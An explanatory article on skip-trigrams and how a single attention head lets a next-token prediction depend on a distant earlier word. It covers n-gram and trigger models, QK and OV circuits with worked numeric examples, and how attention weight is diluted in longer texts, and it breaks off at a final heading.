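# Skip-trigrams: how an attention head lets a next-word prediction depend on a word far back in the text

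## What a skip-trigram is, and why a bigram model cannot express it

A skip-trigram is a pattern of three words in which the first can be any distance before the other two. It is usually written A … B → C, meaning that when the current word is B and A occurred somewhere earlier, C becomes more likely as the next word. An example is keep … in → mind. After "Please keep the deadline in", most readers expect "mind". They would not expect it from "in" alone, because thousands of words can follow "in". The expectation depends on "keep", three words earlier, and would remain if "the deadline" were replaced by "that" or "what your sister told you".

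The idea is used in the study of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied what the weights of very small transformers compute. They claimed that a transformer with a single layer of attention and nothing else amounts to a bigram model plus several collections of skip-trigrams. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. The collections of skip-trigrams come from the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

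A footnote in that paper traces the name to the "skip-gram" of Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The name is borrowed loosely, because Mikolov's skip-gram is a training task for learning word vectors. The model uses the current word to predict the words on both sides of it, up to some maximum distance (ten words in most of the experiments). The range is drawn at random for each word, up to that maximum, so distant words are targets less often than near ones. A skip-gram therefore pairs two words in either order, while a skip-trigram has three tokens in a fixed order, with C directly after B. Some papers call the same pattern a "skip-gram rule". Elhage and colleagues call A the source token, B the destination token and C the output token.

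### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model assigns probabilities to whatever may come next in a text. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". Current models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The models of Elhage and colleagues have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A model that predicts one token at a time also gives the probability of a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

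Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, give the standard form of the prediction step. The model turns the text so far into a vector, and an output matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p(C) = exp(z_C) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here z_C is the logit of token C, and the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding δ to the logit of C alone multiplies the odds of C by exp(δ). In this sense, part of a model can "raise" a token without changing the rest of the computation.

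Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(actual next token) over the training text. The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token that had probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token that had probability 1/1000 has a loss of about ten. Older work mostly reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, gives the example of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words, which has a perplexity of 100, or a loss of about 6.6 bits.

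### Two texts that end in the same word

A bigram model is a table with one row for each possible current token B. The row lists the probability p(C | B) of each possible next token C, and nothing earlier in the text affects these probabilities.

"Please keep the deadline in" and "My sister was born in" both end in "in", so a bigram model must use the same row for both and give "mind" the same probability, even though "mind" is a likely next word only in the first. The best the model can do is use the frequency of "mind" after "in" across all texts.

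Suppose that "mind" follows "in" 0.2% of the time overall, but 10% of the time when "keep" came earlier. At the word "mind" in "keep the deadline in mind", a bigram model has a surprise of −log₂ 0.002, or about 9.0 bits. A model that also uses "keep" has a surprise of −log₂ 0.10, or about 3.3 bits. The difference is log₂ 50, about 5.6 bits, because the probability is 50 times higher. The odds of "mind" rise from 1 to 499 to 1 to 9, a factor of about 55, so its logit must rise by ln 55, about 4.0, if the other logits stay the same.

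Raising the probability of "mind" makes the prediction worse whenever another token follows "in", which happens nine times out of ten even with "keep" in the text. Those other tokens now share 90% of the probability instead of 99.8%, so the loss is 0.15 bits higher each time one of them occurs. On balance the model gains 0.1 × 5.64 − 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.43 bits, at each "in" that has a "keep" before it. If that holds for one "in" in a hundred, the average gain over all occurrences of "in" is a little under 0.005 bits, including a tiny gain from lowering the probability of "mind" where "keep" is absent. Because a single skip-trigram barely changes the average, even when it greatly improves a few predictions, any sizeable improvement has to come from a great many of them.

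The same reasoning holds for any words and any frequencies. Write H(C | B) for the entropy of the next token given the current one, meaning the average surprise of a predictor that knows the true frequencies in every row of the table. For any bigram model,

average loss = H(C | B) + D

where D is the average divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true rows and the model's rows. D is never negative, so no amount of data or training takes a bigram model below H(C | B). Now let X stand for some fact about the earlier text, such as whether "keep" occurred in it. A model that can use X as well has a lower floor, H(C | B, X), and the difference between the two floors is the conditional mutual information

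I(C; X | B) = H(C | B) − H(C | B, X)

This is the most the earlier word can contribute. It is zero when X makes no difference to the next token once B is fixed, and positive otherwise. For the row "in" of the invented example, it is just under 0.005 bits, provided that "keep" does not change the relative frequencies of the other continuations. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, described language modelling in these terms, as finding sources of information in the preceding text and using them to bring the cross-entropy down towards the true entropy of the language, which researchers can bound but not measure.

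### Why a longer window is a poor remedy

The natural response is to let the model use more of the preceding words. An n-gram model uses the previous n − 1 tokens, so a trigram model uses two and a 5-gram model uses four. A 4-gram model can use "keep" to predict "mind" in "keep it in mind", but doing the same in "keep the deadline in mind" takes a 5-gram model.

In their classic form, these models estimate probabilities from counts. To estimate the probability of a word after two others, they divide the number of times all three occurred in sequence by the number of times the first two did. Goodman gives the example of a corpus that contains "party on" twenty times but never "party on Tuesday", so the estimate for "Tuesday" is zero, which is too low. Smoothing methods correct this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not, usually using a shorter context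 to decide how much each receives.

That repair goes wrong for a pattern like keep … in → mind. An n-gram model keeps separate counts for "keep it in", "keep that in" and "keep the deadline in", so a thousand examples of the first add nothing to the count for the third. When the exact context is new, the model falls back on a shorter one by dropping the farthest word first. It goes from "keep the deadline in" to "the deadline in" and then to "deadline in", so the first word it loses is "keep", the one that mattered for predicting "mind". In a similar example from Goodman, a 5-gram model that has seen "Show Stan a good time" but never "Show John a good time" backs off to "John a good" and then to "a good", losing "show" in the first step.

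More data helps only slowly, because each token added to the context multiplies the number of possible contexts by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion contexts of two tokens and about 6 × 10¹⁸ contexts of four. Most never occur in any corpus. Goodman measured the gains from longer contexts on business news, using models of up to 20-grams. With his full training set of about 280 million words, going from 4-grams to 5-grams lowered cross-entropy by 0.06 bits per word, going to 6-grams lowered it by another 0.02, and going to 7-grams by another 0.01. With 100,000 words of training data, the gains levelled off at trigrams.

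A window also prevents words outside it from influencing the prediction, and the effect of each word inside it depends on its exact position. Rosenfeld compares "gold prices fell to" with "gold prices fell yesterday to". A trigram model predicts the next word from "fell to" in the first case and from "yesterday to" in the second, and treats the two as unrelated, although nearly the same words could follow either.

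### Earlier models that paired distant words

Researchers in speech recognition knew all this well before transformers and built several kinds of model around it.

A bigram model can be changed to use a word further back: a model of distance d predicts the next word from the word d places before it and ignores the words between. Rosenfeld reports that he and his colleagues built such models from a million words of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, and computed their perplexity on that same text. It was 83 at distance 1, 119 at distance 2, 135 at distance 4, and 138 or 139 from distance 5 to 10. At distance 1,000, which served as a control because no useful connection should remain, it was 141. Compared with the control, the adjacent word reduced uncertainty about the next word by about 0.76 bits, and a word five to ten places back reduced it by about 0.02. Rosenfeld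 took this as evidence that some information exists further back, spread thinly over the whole earlier text. He objected that the method splits the evidence, because it puts examples of a word pair at distance 3 and examples of the same pair at distance 4 in separate tables and never combines them.

Trigger pairs avoid the split by ignoring distance. If one word of the pair occurs anywhere earlier in the document, the probability of the other changes. *Word Triggers and EM* (Tillmann and Ney, 1997) traces research on selecting such pairs back to 1984, and *Adaptive Language Modeling Using the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Lau, Rosenfeld and Roukos) combined triggers with ordinary trigrams. Rosenfeld was motivated partly by a guessing game at IBM, in which people with access to a whole document competed against a trigram model at predicting the next word. In 40% of the cases where the people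 did better, the next word or a related one had already occurred in the document.

Rosenfeld ranked candidate pairs by average mutual information, which takes into account both how strongly the first word affects the second and how often the first word occurs. "Brest" makes "Litovsk" almost certain but is rare, so a model with room for only one pair may do better with "stock" and "bond". "Stock" makes "bond" only somewhat more likely, but it is very common in financial news. Combining a trigger model with a trigram model by weighted averaging lowered perplexity from 170 to 153. Combining them more carefully, with the maximum entropy method, lowered perplexity by 32–39% against the baseline on the *Wall Street Journal* and cut a speech recogniser's errors by 10–14%. These effects were large for the period and are strong evidence that words outside the window matter.

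But a trigger pair has only two words. The pair keep → mind does not include "in", so it raises the probability of "mind" at every later position, whether the current word is "in", "the" or "my". In *A Model of Lexical Attraction and Repulsion*, Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty started from a trigram model's probability for the next word, multiplied it by exp(λ) for every trigger pair that applied, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. Their 41,263 pairs included "energy" with "gas" and "Voyager" with "Neptune". The trigram model can still give "mind" a low probability after "the", but "keep" multiplies that probability by the same factor at every position, apart from the rescaling, whereas in a skip-trigram the boost depends on the current word. They also found that the attraction between paired words fades with distance, which earlier trigger models had ignored.

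The closest of these models to a transformer in its arithmetic is probably that of Simons, Ney and Martin, in *Distant Bigram Language Modelling Using Maximum Entropy*. For a next word w, with v just before it and u one place further back, the model computes a score

λ_D(u, w) + λ_B(v, w) + λ_U(w)

and puts the scores of all candidate words through a softmax. The middle term is a bigram table and the last reflects how common w is in general. The first adds the influence of the more distant word directly to the score, much as an attention head adds to a logit. On 4.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* the best conventional bigram model reached a perplexity of 205.4 on held-out text, and this one reached 169.5. Averaging probabilities from the same sources, in place of adding scores, gave only 193.4, so the way of combining the evidence accounts for much of the gain. A full trigram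 model did better than either, at 152.9, and a mixture of it with the additive model reached 144.0. The distance in λ_D is fixed at two, however, and the term does not depend on v. The word u pushes w up or down by the same amount whatever stands between them.

Skipping models, finally, do look at combinations of words. They are n-gram models with a gap in the context, so that "show ___ a good" can predict "time" whatever word fills the blank. Goodman tested several at the 5-gram level and found small gains, which peaked at around ten million words of training text, presumably because a larger text already contains most of the sequences an ordinary 5-gram model needs. Versions built from pairs of words did considerably better when compared with a plain trigram model. His experiments also showed that the word immediately before the prediction is by far the most important one to keep in the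 context, which fits the skip-trigram, where B always occupies that position. But the gaps in a skipping model are at fixed positions within a short window, and keep … in → mind needs a gap of any length.

### A transformer without attention

A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding, and ends by turning a vector into logits, the unembedding. The layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues start their analysis with the case of no layers at all, where the model consists of two matrices:

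logits = W_U W_E t

Here t is a column with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by W_E gives that token's embedding, and multiplying the embedding by W_U gives one logit per vocabulary token. The logit of C after B is the dot product of row C of W_U with column B of W_E. The formula uses only the current token, so this is a bigram model. If each logit equals log p(C | B), the softmax returns p(C | B), and the loss equals H(C | B), the lowest a bigram model can reach.

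In practice the product can only approximate that table, which has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. With 768 numbers per embedding, the usual size in the models of Elhage and colleagues, the two matrices hold about 77 million weights, about 3% of the number of entries in the table. Training therefore has to compress the table by giving similar embeddings to tokens with similar continuations. Wider embeddings would make the approximation closer, but "Please keep the deadline in" and "My sister was born in" would still give identical logits.

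A transformer with layers still has the term W_U W_E, because each layer adds its output to the embedding instead of replacing it. This leaves a route from the current token's embedding straight to the logits, which Elhage and colleagues call the direct path. It can carry only bigram information, such as the tendency of "Obama" to follow "Barack". Other parts of the model also affect which token follows which, so the direct path need not match the bigram frequencies in the training text. It tends to hold the bigram information that the other parts don't supply.

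Full-sized transformers can also store bigram knowledge outside the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models of up to a billion parameters for a small subset of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights except the embeddings and unembeddings were set to zero. In the largest model, Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to produce surprise values that had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a true bigram model. The largest share of these weights lay in the first feed-forward (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. The small models of Elhage and colleagues have no such layers, which is part of why their direct path is so easy to interpret.

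Feed-forward layers cannot bring "keep" into the prediction after "in", because they too work on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. Svete and Cotterell prove that a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly, and that three heads, each fixed on one of the three most recent tokens, are enough for a 4-gram model. Their proof covers idealised kinds of attention that can give most positions zero weight, and it concerns what a transformer could represent, which may differ from what training produces. A head can also select earlier tokens by what they are, regardless of position, so "keep" can affect the prediction after "in" across a gap that no n-gram table covers.

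## How one attention head turns an earlier word into a changed prediction

An attention head gives a weight to every token up to and including the current one, then adds a contribution from each of those tokens to the prediction, in proportion to its weight. For keep … in → mind, "keep" has to receive a large weight when the current token is "in", and the contribution of "keep" has to raise the logit of "mind". In a model with a single layer of heads and no feed-forward layers, the whole calculation from text to logits can be written as one formula.

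### The steps inside a head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design as part of the transformer, a model for machine translation. Elhage and colleagues use the same kind of head in their small models. Most of these models have 12 heads, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, while an embedding has 768.

The calculation starts with the embeddings. If t_j is the column that marks which token stands at position j, the embedding of that token is x_j = W_E t_j. It depends on nothing but the token, so "keep" has the same embedding in every text. The head multiplies the embeddings by three matrices of learned weights. Write i for the current position and j for any position up to i:

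q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

These vectors are the query, the key and the value. The query of "in" encodes which tokens matter to this head when the current token is "in". The key of "keep" encodes the information about "keep" that the head compares with that query, and its value encodes what "keep" will contribute if it receives weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the arrangement to a memory searched by content, with the query as the request, the key as the address and the value as the stored content. Unlike an ordinary memory, a head returns a weighted average of everything stored.

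To compare a query with a key, the head takes their dot product: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It then divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, here √64 = 8, to get the attention score. Dot products tend to be larger for vectors with more entries. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently around zero with variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors has variance 64, or a typical size of 8. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that dot products of that size would make the softmax's gradients, the signals that adjust the weights during training, extremely small.

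Tokens after the current one must not count, because the model is supposed to predict them. A causal mask takes care of this by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. The softmax then turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

a(i,j) = exp(score of j) / Σ_{m≤i} exp(score of m)

Softmax also turns logits into probabilities, but here it is applied to positions in the text instead of tokens in the vocabulary. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The current token also has a weight, so a head can attend to "in" itself and contribute to the model's bigram predictions.

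Next the head averages the values using these weights, which gives r_i = Σ_j a(i,j) v_j. A fourth matrix, W_O, expands the 64 numbers of r_i to 768, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the current token. The unembedding W_U turns the sum into logits.

The number of steps is the same whether "keep" is two tokens back or a thousand. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a model on attention alone. In a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time, information about "keep" would have to persist through an update at every token in between. These long paths make distant connections harder to learn.

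### Multiplying out the steps

The steps describe how a computer runs the model, but they do not show directly what "keep" does to "mind". For that, Elhage and colleagues write the model as one product and expand it into a sum, a technique they call path expansion. With h standing for a head, the logits at position i are

W_U ( x_i + Σ_h W_O^h Σ_{j≤i} a^h(i,j) W_V^h x_j )

Replacing each x_j by W_E t_j and multiplying out the bracket gives

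W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j≤i} a^h(i,j) W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

Each term is now a path from one token to the logits. The first is the direct path, which the model without layers also had. Every other term starts at the token in position j and passes through one head.

Elhage and colleagues call the matrix product W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E the OV circuit, after the output and value matrices. It is the same for every text. Multiplying it by t_j picks out the column for one token, which holds one number for each token in the vocabulary. The entry o(A,C) is the change in the logit of C when source token A gets an attention weight of 1. The change is half as large at a weight of 0.5.

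The scores have a table of their own, the QK circuit. Its entry s(B,A) is the score that destination token B gives source token A:

s(B,A) = (W_Q W_E t_B) · (W_K W_E t_A) / 8

Elhage and colleagues leave the 8 out of their formulas, which changes nothing of substance because W_Q can absorb it. If the current token is B and the token at position j is A_j, the logit of C is then

z_C = b(B,C) + Σ_h Σ_{j≤i} a^h(i,j) o^h(A_j,C)

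Here b(B,C) is the entry of the direct path, and a^h(i,j) is exp(s^h(B,A_j)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all positions up to i.

This resembles the distant bigram model of Simons, Ney and Martin, except that the distant word can be anywhere earlier in the text, and the head multiplies that word's term by an attention weight that depends on the current token.

The destination token determines how much weight each source token gets, through the QK table, and the source token alone determines how a given amount of weight changes the logits, through the OV table. Elhage and colleagues note that the weight on "keep" strictly depends on every token so far, since they all appear in the denominator of the softmax, so earlier tokens can affect one another's influence. But once "keep" has a weight of 0.8, it adds 0.8 × o(keep, C) to the logit of every token C, whatever the current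 token is. If "in" and "at" both give "keep" that weight, the logits change by the same amounts after either word. This is why a head that has learned "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also promotes "keep in bay".

### What the tables are, and how to read them

Researchers use these tables to read the weights in terms of tokens, but a running model never builds them. Elhage and colleagues point out that building them would be horribly inefficient, and the model does just as well with the four small matrices. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes the attention weights, which the model recomputes for every text, from the matrices behind the QK and OV tables, which stay fixed after training.

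Every query, key and value has only 64 numbers, so each table has a rank of at most 64 and its entries are not independent. Two tokens with similar keys get similar scores from every destination token, and two tokens with similar values have similar effects on every output token.

The individual numbers in a query or key have no meaning of their own. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. This is why Elhage and colleagues work with the product of W_Q and W_K. The scores in the QK table, which belong to pairs of tokens, do not change under such a rotation.

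Adding the same number to every score in the row for "in" leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax divides out the common factor. A score of 3 for "keep" is therefore high only if the other tokens in the text score lower in that row. The same score in the row for "at" may correspond to a very different weight. Elhage and colleagues treat this as an open technical problem, with no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale. The problem makes it harder to list a model's strongest skip-trigrams.

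OV entries are simpler, since they are changes in logits, and only the differences between entries for the same source token matter.

### Why heads add

Vaswani and colleagues describe a layer of several heads a little differently. They join the averaged values of all heads end to end into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head, and observe that multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results gives the same answer. Only the second description makes it plain that each head adds its own contribution and that no head affects what another head in the same layer computes.

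The unembedding is also a matrix multiplication, so the additions carry through to the logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split the logits of a transformer of any depth into one direct contribution from each component. If two heads each add 2 to the logit of "mind", each multiplies the word's odds by about 7.4, and together they multiply the odds by about 55.

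One head's tables are not enough to determine what the model predicts. A second head might lower the score for "mind" by as much as the first raises it, or might produce the whole effect while the first head's entry is zero. Elhage and colleagues compare this to reading the weights of a linear regression with correlated inputs, where an effect can be split among several variables or shifted from one to another.

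### A worked example: "She will keep all the points in"

Our example uses a model with a single head and the seven tokens of "She will keep all the points in". We assume that the direct path alone gives "mind" a probability of 0.2% after "in". For simplicity, the head's vectors have two numbers instead of 64, and we leave out the division of the scores.

The query of "in" is (2, 1) and the key of "keep" is (1.5, 0.18), so their dot product is s(in, keep) = 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.18 = 3.18. The key of "the" is (1, −2), which gives 2 − 2 = 0, and the other five tokens also score 0. The matrices W_O and W_U together turn a value (u, w) into a change of u + 2w in the logit of "mind". The value of "keep" is (1, 2), so o(keep, mind) = 1 + 4 = 5. The value of "the" is (2, −1), which gives 2 − 2 = 0, and the other five tokens don't change the logit of "mind" either.

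| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Effect on "mind" at weight 1 | Actual change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 3.18 | 24 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 |
| She, will, all, the, points, in (each) | 0 | 1 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven together | | 30 | 1 | | 4 |

The exponential of 3.18 is about 24 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the exponentials for the seven tokens add up to about 30 and "keep" gets an attention weight of 24/30, or 0.8. The head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the logit of "mind". If it changes no other logit, the odds of "mind" grow by a factor of exp(4), about 55, from 0.002/0.998 to about 0.109. Its probability rises from 0.2% to about 9.9%.

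In a real head, "keep" would change thousands of other logits as well. Suppose it also raises the logit of "touch", as in "keep in touch", by 3.2, and that "touch" started with a probability of 0.1%. The logit of "mind" still rises by 4, but its probability now reaches only about 9.7%, because the probability of "touch" has risen to about 2.2%. Contributions to the logits add, but the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so raising one word's logit lowers the probability of every other word.

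If "list" replaces "keep", the text reads "She will list all the points in". We assume that "list" has a score of 0 and no effect on "mind", so all seven tokens get a weight of 1/7. Each weight multiplies an OV entry of 0, so the logit of "mind" does not change and its probability stays at 0.2%.

In this second text, the head's weights still summed to 1, as they always do, and the prediction stayed the same only because nothing the head attended to affected "mind". With thousands of possible source tokens, it would be hard to train a head so that all of them were harmless. Trained heads often instead put most of their weight on a token that is nearly always available, such as the marker at the start of a text or a newline. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) calls this token a sink and holds that every head needs one for the times when it has nothing to return.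 Elhage and colleagues call it a resting position and add that the value vector there tends to be small, so a large weight moves very little information.

A sink also helps when "keep" is present but the current token is the wrong one. In "She will keep all the points of", if "of" gives all seven tokens a score of 0, "keep" still gets a weight of 1/7. The head then raises the logit of "mind" by 5/7, or about 0.71, which wrongly doubles its odds after "of". A score of 0 gives "keep" a very small weight only if another token scores much higher. A start marker before the sentence can be that token, with no effect on the logits and a score of 5 from every destination token. The exponential of 5 is about 148, so after "of" the weight on "keep" falls to 1 in 155 and the logit of "mind" rises by only 0.03. To keep its weight of 0.8 after "in", "keep" now needs a score of about 6.4. The start marker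 also helps more when "keep" is missing, since it receives over 95% of the weight in "She will list all the points in". A strongly negative score for "keep" after "of" would also work, but the model would have to learn such a score separately for every destination token that should give "keep" little weight.

However high the score of "keep" rises, its weight cannot exceed 1, so the head can add at most 5 to the logit of "mind". If a second "keep" replaces one of the other six words, the two together get 48/53 of the weight, about 0.91, and raise the logit by about 4.5, so the second "keep" does not double the effect. A longer text reduces the effect, because every additional token takes some of the weight.

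### Holding the attention weights fixed

In the formula, the tokens determine the attention weights through the QK table and the contributions through the OV table. To justify treating these two effects separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run records the attention weights, and the second uses those recorded weights instead of computing new ones. They call this freezing the attention patterns.

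If the attention weights are held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Changing the token at position j from A to A′ changes the logit of C by a(i,j) × [o(A′,C) − o(A,C)]. This amount doesn't depend on any other token, so the effect of changing two earlier tokens is the sum of their separate effects. In a one-layer attention-only model, the only nonlinear step before the logits is the calculation of the attention weights.

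The example shows how much freezing the attention weights leaves out. Suppose "bear", another verb that goes with "in mind", replaces "keep" in the version without a start marker, with o(bear, mind) = 6 and s(in, bear) = 2. If the weights are frozen at their old values, "bear" gets the weight of 0.8 that "keep" had, and the head adds 4.8 to the logit of "mind", more than it did for "keep". In an ordinary run, the head recomputes the weight. The exponential of 2 is about 7.4, so "bear" gets 7.4/13.4, or 0.55, and the head adds only 3.3, less than it did for "keep". The frozen run shows exactly what "bear" contributes at a given weight, but it can't be used to predict what the model will do when the word changes.

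Researchers still use the technique on large models, and they have run into the same limitation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends earlier work on attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal features influence one another on a particular text. In that earlier work, researchers froze the attention weights to make these influences linear. In one case, the text mentioned an "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after "Aunt", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally". The graph showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model had attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Kamath and colleagues report that this missing information made the graphs useless for many texts.

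Their remedy relies on scores being bilinear before the softmax, as s(B,A) is. This means that a score is linear in the current position's vector when the other position's vector stays fixed, and vice versa. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, so one can see which pairs made it high. This is hardly necessary in a one-layer model, because the vectors are token embeddings and the QK table already lists the score of every pair of tokens. In the example, "in" attends to "keep" because s(in, keep) is 3.18 while the other scores are 0.

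### What the simplified model leaves out

The formula for z_C describes a transformer without feed-forward layers, biases or layer normalisation. The largest omission is the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues. A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It comes after the attention heads, so the vector at "in" already contains what a head has brought over from "keep". The layer can therefore respond to the combination of the two words, which the OV table cannot do.

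Path expansion still works up to the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer. A table much like the OV table gives how much "keep", at a weight of 1, raises or lowers the input to each neuron in that layer. After the nonlinear function, the contributions of separate tokens no longer add. In a model with feed-forward layers, o(keep, mind) is therefore only the direct effect of "keep" on "mind", and the head can have a further positive or negative effect through the neurons.

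Many models add constants, called biases, after multiplying by a matrix. A bias in the keys adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so it cancels in the softmax. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves that omitting it doesn't affect attention. A bias in the queries adds a score that depends only on the source token, as *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) shows, so a head can favour certain tokens whatever the current token is. This is a convenient way to make a sink. A bias in the values adds the same vector at every position, because the attention weights sum to 1. In a one-layer attention-only model, this adds a constant to each output token's logit, which is the only new kind of term the formula would need to account for biases.

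Layer normalisation takes a vector, subtracts the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Researchers can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. At the input of a one-layer model, they can also do the division in advance for the whole vocabulary, because it acts on token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues do this when they compute skip-trigrams. Before the unembedding, however, the vector contains the contributions of all the heads, so the divisor varies from text to text. At each position, the division scales the direct path and every head's contribution by the same factor. A rise of 4 in the logit of "mind" might therefore be 3.5 in one text and 4.5 in another, even with the same attention weight on "keep".

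Models may not need this division much after training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from every model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family, and the cross-entropy loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. This is good evidence that a transformer can predict text well without layer normalisation, but weaker support for ignoring the division when analysing a model that still has it, because the scale in such a model still varies.

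The tables s(B,A) and o(A,C) also leave out position, which real models use. Elhage and colleagues add position information only when they compute queries and keys, so it changes the scores but not the OV table. *RoVE* (2026) describes the same division for rotary embeddings, a popular scheme in which the score depends on the two tokens and the distance between them, and the OV matrix stays fixed. In the one-layer, one-head models of *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the model adds a learned position vector to each token embedding at the start. Position then also affects the values and the direct path, so "keep" contributes a slightly different vector as the third token of a text than as the thirtieth. In all of these designs, the score of "keep" can depend on its place in the text as well as on the words.

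## How far back the earlier word can be

A skip-trigram, by definition, allows any distance between A and B. The attention score s(B,A) fits this because it depends only on the two tokens. If "keep" scores 3.18 when it stands three tokens before "in", it also scores 3.18 when it stands 3,000 tokens before. The same holds for any distance up to the context limit, which is the longest text the model can process. In a one-layer attention-only model without position information, the order of the earlier words doesn't matter either. The model adds up the same terms in any order, so "Please keep the deadline in" and "deadline the keep Please in" give identical logits. Deeper models are less restricted, and *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) notes that models with a causal mask can learn something about position even when nothing in their design encodes it.

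An equal score does not mean an equal effect, however, because the softmax compares "keep" with every other token in the text.

### Dilution in longer texts

In the seven-token example, "keep" got a weight of 0.8 against six tokens with a score of 0. Against 600 such tokens, its weight is 24/624, or about 0.04. The logit of "mind" then rises by about 0.2 instead of 4, and its probability rises only from 0.2% to 0.24%.

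If N other tokens all score 0, a token with score s gets the weight a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + N). Solving for the score gives

s = ln N + ln(a / (1 − a))

For a weight of 0.8, the second term is ln 4, about 1.39. The required score therefore grows with the logarithm of the length, rising by about 2.3 each time the length increases tenfold.

| Other tokens | Weight of "keep" at a score of 3.18 | Rise in the logit of "mind" | Score needed for a weight of 0.8 |
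|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 3.18 |
| 60 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 5.48 |
| 600 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 7.78 |
| 6,000 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 10.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 15.20 |

This growth is slow, and a score high enough for a long text also works in a short one. With a score of 10.09, "keep" gets nearly all the weight against six other tokens, and the logit of "mind" rises by 5 instead of 4. The same score could therefore work for any text up to about 6,000 tokens.

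But any given score becomes too low once the text is long enough. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the scores at one position differ by at most δ, no token among n can get a weight above exp(δ)/n. A finite vocabulary puts a fixed bound on δ, so in a long enough text every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The paper also shows that a large δ requires large numbers in the query and key matrices.

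To see how large δ is in practice, they ran Google's Gemma 2B on a file of about 4,000 tokens of computer code. δ ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across the model's heads and averaged 5.69. The exponential of 5.69 is about 296, so a head with the average spread could give no token more than about 7% of its weight at that length. A head with a spread of 14.78 could give a single token over 99%. This suggests only some heads can pick out one word among thousands, although a head might show a wider spread on a text that contains the words it matches.

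The weights still sum to 1, so any weight that "keep" loses goes to other tokens, and their effects on the logits replace its effect. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this replacement in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model that they trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. With 500 documents, the right document's contribution to one layer's attention output was 0.91 times the size of the whole output. With 10,000, the ratio was 0.01, although the whole output had shrunk by only 36%. The later layers therefore received a vector of similar size that came almost entirely from the wrong documents. The model restarts its position count at each document, so greater distance cannot explain the change.

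The model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. Part of that drop reflects a harder task, since the accuracy of a conventional search system that compares one vector per document with the query also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, on the same collections. The model had also trained on only 256 documents at a time. Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. That fits the same explanation, but the accuracy figures alone can't establish it.

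### Scaling the scores with length

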